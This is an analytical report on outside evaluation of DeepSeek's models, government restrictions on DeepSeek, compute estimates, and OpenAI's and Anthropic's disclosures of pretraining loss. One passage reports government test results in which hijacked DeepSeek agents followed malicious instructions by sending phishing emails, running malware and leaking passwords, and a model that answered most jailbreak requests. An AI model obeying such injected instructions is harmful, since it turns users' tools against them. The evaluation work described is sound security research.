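The US government later began to publish its own tests of DeepSeek's models. The work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 CAISI compared R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

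| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cybersecurity tasks | Best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1 |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 agents were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, American models 8% |
| Downloads of DeepSeek models | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

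In the hijacking tests, CAISI exposed agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to instructions meant to divert them from what the user had asked for. In simulations, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away passwords. In the jailbreaking tests, CAISI used a common trick for getting around a model's refusals. It called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

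Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The performance results do not show that people had overrated R1 in January, because the American models included GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. The cost result also depends on the one American model chosen for comparison. The security results are more useful because they describe a weakness that DeepSeek's published scores did not measure and that no estimate of its training cost could have revealed.

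CAISI's next major test, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, was more informative about the gap between the two countries. It treated models like students sitting an exam. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the pattern of successes and failures, then converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

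By this measure, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old, but on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, it matched models that were only about two months old.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
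| PortBench (translating software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests. Two of them use unpublished questions, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have seen them in training. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make it unlikely that CAISI picked the tests to make V4 Pro look bad.

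The eight-month lag is still an average of very different results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but was well behind it in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and a different weighting would give a different lag. Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests that use private questions. But CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so its findings did not all favour American companies.

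CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips. It did not need DeepSeek's permission or servers because DeepSeek had published the weights. V3's weights had been public since December 2024, so a government laboratory could in principle have tested V3 the same way a month before the markets reacted.

### Restricting its use

Bans came much sooner than the evaluations. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, citing data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). By the middle of that month, Texas, New York and Virginia had also acted, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

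Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 11 February. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, his reasons included the Chinese government's possible access to user data, unencrypted transmission and weak resistance to jailbreaking. These concerns did not depend on how DeepSeek had trained R1 or what it had cost.

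The federal government took longer. In June 2026, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Washington was delaying the blacklisting to avoid a conflict with Beijing. But on 24 July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. It did not publish the order until 20 October. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also dates the order to July.

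DHS acted under a 2018 law on the security of government suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a council of federal agencies reviews public and secret information about a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the defence department for the military and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

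Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order at length. It gave agencies 60 days from its issue to request an exception with a "compelling justification". Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence agencies' national security systems. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

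The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and website. DHS notes that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to company systems, and that users' questions could reveal sensitive information. An American company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers does not send those questions to China. For such products, DHS says only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's hijacking results are a better argument for caution, because a model that obeys malicious instructions can do so on any server.

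Agencies may also find it hard to tell which products the order covers, because anyone can build on open weights, and DeepSeek itself trained versions of Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes an earlier, narrower Senate proposal that targeted the DeepSeek application and later services from companies that High-Flyer owns.

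China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), an editorial from the state-run Global Times on People's Daily Online, complained that DHS relied on words such as "may" and offered no hard evidence. That is a fair description of parts of the order. The editorial also claimed that nobody had ever found DeepSeek to pose the risks DHS named, but CAISI had published measurements of security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models a year earlier.

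The editorial also credited DeepSeek with building an "R1-class model with a training cost of roughly $6 million" and matching American models that had cost hundreds of millions. It did not mention that DeepSeek had left research costs out of the figure, an omission many people made in January 2025.

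## How far the same methods work on developers that publish less

If DeepSeek had released R1 the way OpenAI released o1, as an app and a paid service with no papers or weights, observers in January 2025 could still have tested the model, timed its answers and compared its price with o1's. They would not have known how many parameters it had, how much text DeepSeek had trained it on or how many GPU hours that took, and they would not have had the $5.576 million figure. Google had released a cheap reasoning model in roughly this way a month earlier without upsetting the market.

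People misread a cost figure that DeepSeek had published. A more secretive company would have withheld the figure, so people could not have misread it, but they would also have had no way to check a rumour about the cost.

### What outsiders can still measure

| Quantity | Evidence for V3 and R1 | Evidence at a closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests on the downloaded weights | Tests through the paid service, on released models only |
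| Final-run compute | Parameters, training tokens and GPU hours | Guesses from price, speed and chip supply |
| Development compute | Almost none | Company accounts, investor documents and leaks |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability and compute, but no training data | Capability without the compute |
| Pace of internal research | Dates of papers and releases | Release dates and whatever the developer chooses to report |

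Capability is the easiest of these to measure at a closed developer, because customers can question any model on sale. Epoch AI combines public test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI also used the index to find, without any developer's records, that the best models improved almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. Later researchers can't repeat the tests if a company changes or withdraws the model behind its service, but anyone can still run the January 2025 version of R1.

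The development compute of some closed American companies is easier to study than DeepSeek's. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is public, while DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund and has never published its budget. Even so, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes its estimates of frontier developers' computing power as "more tentative than our standard data work".

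Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure even at an open developer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they report that better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. DeepSeek published its recipe but not its text, so its papers let outsiders study the smaller source of progress in this experiment. The balance may be different in large runs, since V3 took about 330,000 times as much computing as the largest models in the experiment.

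The pace of research inside a company is the hardest thing to see from outside. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

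Outsiders can sometimes draw further conclusions from a figure a developer publishes. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Starting from that figure, Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. But only Anthropic could supply the figure. Kwa's colleagues Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked instead in public records for signs that discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. Their method needs no disclosure from developers, but it measures whole fields rather than a single company.

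### A compute estimate without the inputs

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated from its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Without those numbers, an observer could have placed V3's compute between that of two models with public figures, DeepSeek's weaker V2 and Meta's broadly comparable but much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

| What the observer has | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Highest ÷ lowest |
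|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and weights | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Weights only | 37 billion | 8.1 to 15 trillion | 1.8 to 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 21 to 405 billion | 8.1 to 15 trillion | 1.0 to 36 × 10^24 | 36 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of active parameters, which can be read from the weights when they are published. Converting the last row to dollars widens it further. If utilisation was between 15% and 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, and a chip cost $2 an hour, the final run cost between $1.6 million and $137 million. An observer with that range could not have told whether a rumoured cost of $6 million was remarkable or false. In practice the range would be even wider, because a closed developer would have hidden V2's figures too.

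Observers can try to narrow such a range by inferring a model's size from its price, since larger models cost more to run. R1 is a good test of this method because several companies sold access to the same weights. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek Debrief* that Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much for R1 as DeepSeek did, but started answering 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek kept its price low by making each chip serve many users at once, which made users wait. It also limited R1 to 64,000 tokens of context, less than many competitors offered. A provider can reach almost any price by changing such settings, so even a large price difference may not reflect a difference in model size.

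A mistake about size matters even more if the observer also uses it to guess the amount of training text. Estimators often assume a fixed number of tokens, r, for each active parameter. With N active parameters, the training compute is then

C = 6 × N × rN = 6rN².

Someone who inferred from Microsoft's higher price that the model had 2.5 times as many parameters would overestimate its compute by a factor of 6.25. The same reasoning would put o1, which cost 27 times as much as R1, at 729 times R1's compute, whereas Epoch AI guessed ten times.

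A disclosure in December 2026 put one real estimate of this kind to the test. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalled that he had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

6 × 120 × (650 billion)² = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

On 4 December Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. Nesov lowered his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

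6 × 60 × (450 billion)² = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nesov's estimate fell by a factor of four, but the new one is still a guess, because many pairs of numbers fit under an upper limit on their product. He could have kept his 650 billion parameters and assumed 39 tokens per parameter, or kept 120 tokens per parameter and assumed 370 billion parameters, and stayed below 10^26 either way. He also points out that McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

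The error also matters for regulation, because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would have fallen below both.

### What people expected after R1

Forecasters had DeepSeek's papers and weights, but these were of limited help in predicting its next model. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release R1's successor, R2, in early May and now wanted it out sooner. That May, DeepSeek instead released R1-0528, an update to R1 made by continuing the reinforcement learning. By early July, Zhou and colleagues wrote of "rumors of a delayed R2".

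DeepSeek released V3.1 before CAISI's September evaluation, but its next full generation did not come out until spring 2026. In late February a US official still described DeepSeek's new model as forthcoming, and in April CAISI tested V4 Pro. No model called R2 had appeared by then.

Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as a successor. R1-0528 came out in the predicted month and was noticeably better at programming, but it was a later version of the same model. If R2 meant a new generation, the forecast was wrong by almost a year. The papers could not have prevented that error because they described finished work, not how many chips DeepSeek had free for its next run or whether its experiments were going well.

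Some people also expected too much of DeepSeek's abilities. The Hugging Face post *Anthropic CEO*, for example, had suggested that open Chinese models might soon overtake American ones. By CAISI's measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. Around the same time, according to Epoch AI, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu said the gap might be "actually widening".

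CAISI had not run the same test on R1, so its result does not show that DeepSeek had fallen further behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own reports, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1, which had come out about six weeks earlier, and V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. By that measure, which favors DeepSeek, its position had hardly changed. The mistake in 2025 was to treat R1's quick arrival as a trend. Several developers followed o1 with reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI suggests that once one company has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into reproducing it. That effort helps them catch up, but not take the lead.

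The evidence that people who had underrated DeepSeek went on to overrate it is mixed. Those who expected an early R2 or expected Chinese developers to take the lead expected too much. Those who expected another Chinese model to come close to the frontier were right, though the one that alarmed investors in July 2026, Kimi K3, came from Moonshot rather than DeepSeek.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

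In late 2026 two closed developers published figures that outsiders had no way to calculate. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms,

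loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) ÷ n.

A lower loss is better. OpenAI measured the loss of its base models, before any later training, on code from its private codebase. Customers get neither the base models nor the code, so nobody outside OpenAI could have produced the figures or can check them.

Two days later, in an analysis for METR titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The factor ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

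Part of the contrast could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If a model's total loss on a passage is 72, its average loss is 0.72 when the passage is split into 100 tokens but 0.90 when it is split into 80, even though the model predicted the passage equally well. This change cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and so made the acceleration look larger than it was. OpenAI also acknowledged that the amount of test text was small.

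Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), argued that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese publication 机器之心, gives the OpenAI figures he used. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

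| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3, which gained most of their ability from reinforcement learning. Loss would also be a poor guide to the ability of DeepSeek's models. V3 and R1 share a base model, so they have the same pretraining loss, yet R1 solved twice as many of the AIME 2024 problems, an improvement that nobody could have predicted from DeepSeek's loss alone.

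The table also provides a small check on Epoch AI's guess about o1's training compute. The guess assumed that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, and the identical losses fit that assumption, but they do not confirm the compute itself because OpenAI published no FLOP figures. Raschka would have liked to see the loss plotted against training FLOP, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Anthropic published a little more, giving an upper limit on compute for most of its recent models, but that is not enough to calculate any one model's efficiency.

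Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan wanted broader measures, so each had a reason to choose examples that suited his case. But both companies also had a reason not to publish. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and McCandlish said much the same about Anthropic's training compute.

### What products and benchmarks had already shown

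Some observers thought the disclosures added less than they seemed to. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains OpenAI's acceleration. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A sudden improvement at that point is roughly what one would expect.

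This is a reasonable explanation of the break, but gw offered it after seeing the chart. An attentive reader could have learned from Brockman's remark that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, but not that the loss was falling several times faster or that the improvement would continue through the autumn.

Benchmarks give the counter-view better support. In a comment from late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and that the ordinary ECI shows this without any internal data. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Others attributed its acceleration to AI agents that help with research. The public scores show the acceleration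 but fit both explanations, which lead to quite different forecasts.

Two public scores, the ECI and METR's own index, did not change pace at the time of OpenAI's break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in that skill could have raised scores earlier, while pretraining was almost flat.

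Outsiders can therefore follow how good a closed developer's products are, which may be enough for a customer or a competitor. They are much less able to tell which stage of training produced an improvement. That matters for forecasting because later reinforcement learning can achieve more with a better base model, as DeepSeek found when it compared V3 with smaller models.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

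All of these methods need a model that people can at least query. DeepSeek had an internal R1 series by 26 December 2024, when the V3 report mentioned it, and 25 days later it released R1. How long DeepSeek had kept the model to itself before the report is unknown. The argument about whether people misjudged R1 concerns a model that anyone could download, so it is weak evidence about how well outsiders would judge a model that its developer withheld.

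Anthropic's figures show how much can be missing. 机器之心 lists three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December. The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested these models itself, so the scores are not independent.

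Pretraining loss had also fallen further than the released models show. Among released models, it fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, but the unreleased November model had reached 0.225. Someone who knew only the released models' losses would have seen about half of the fall since April.

Access to the company does not fully solve this problem. METR examined Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions existed, so readers know that the public evidence is incomplete. Seeing the rest would not have given them a definitive answer, because much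 of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.
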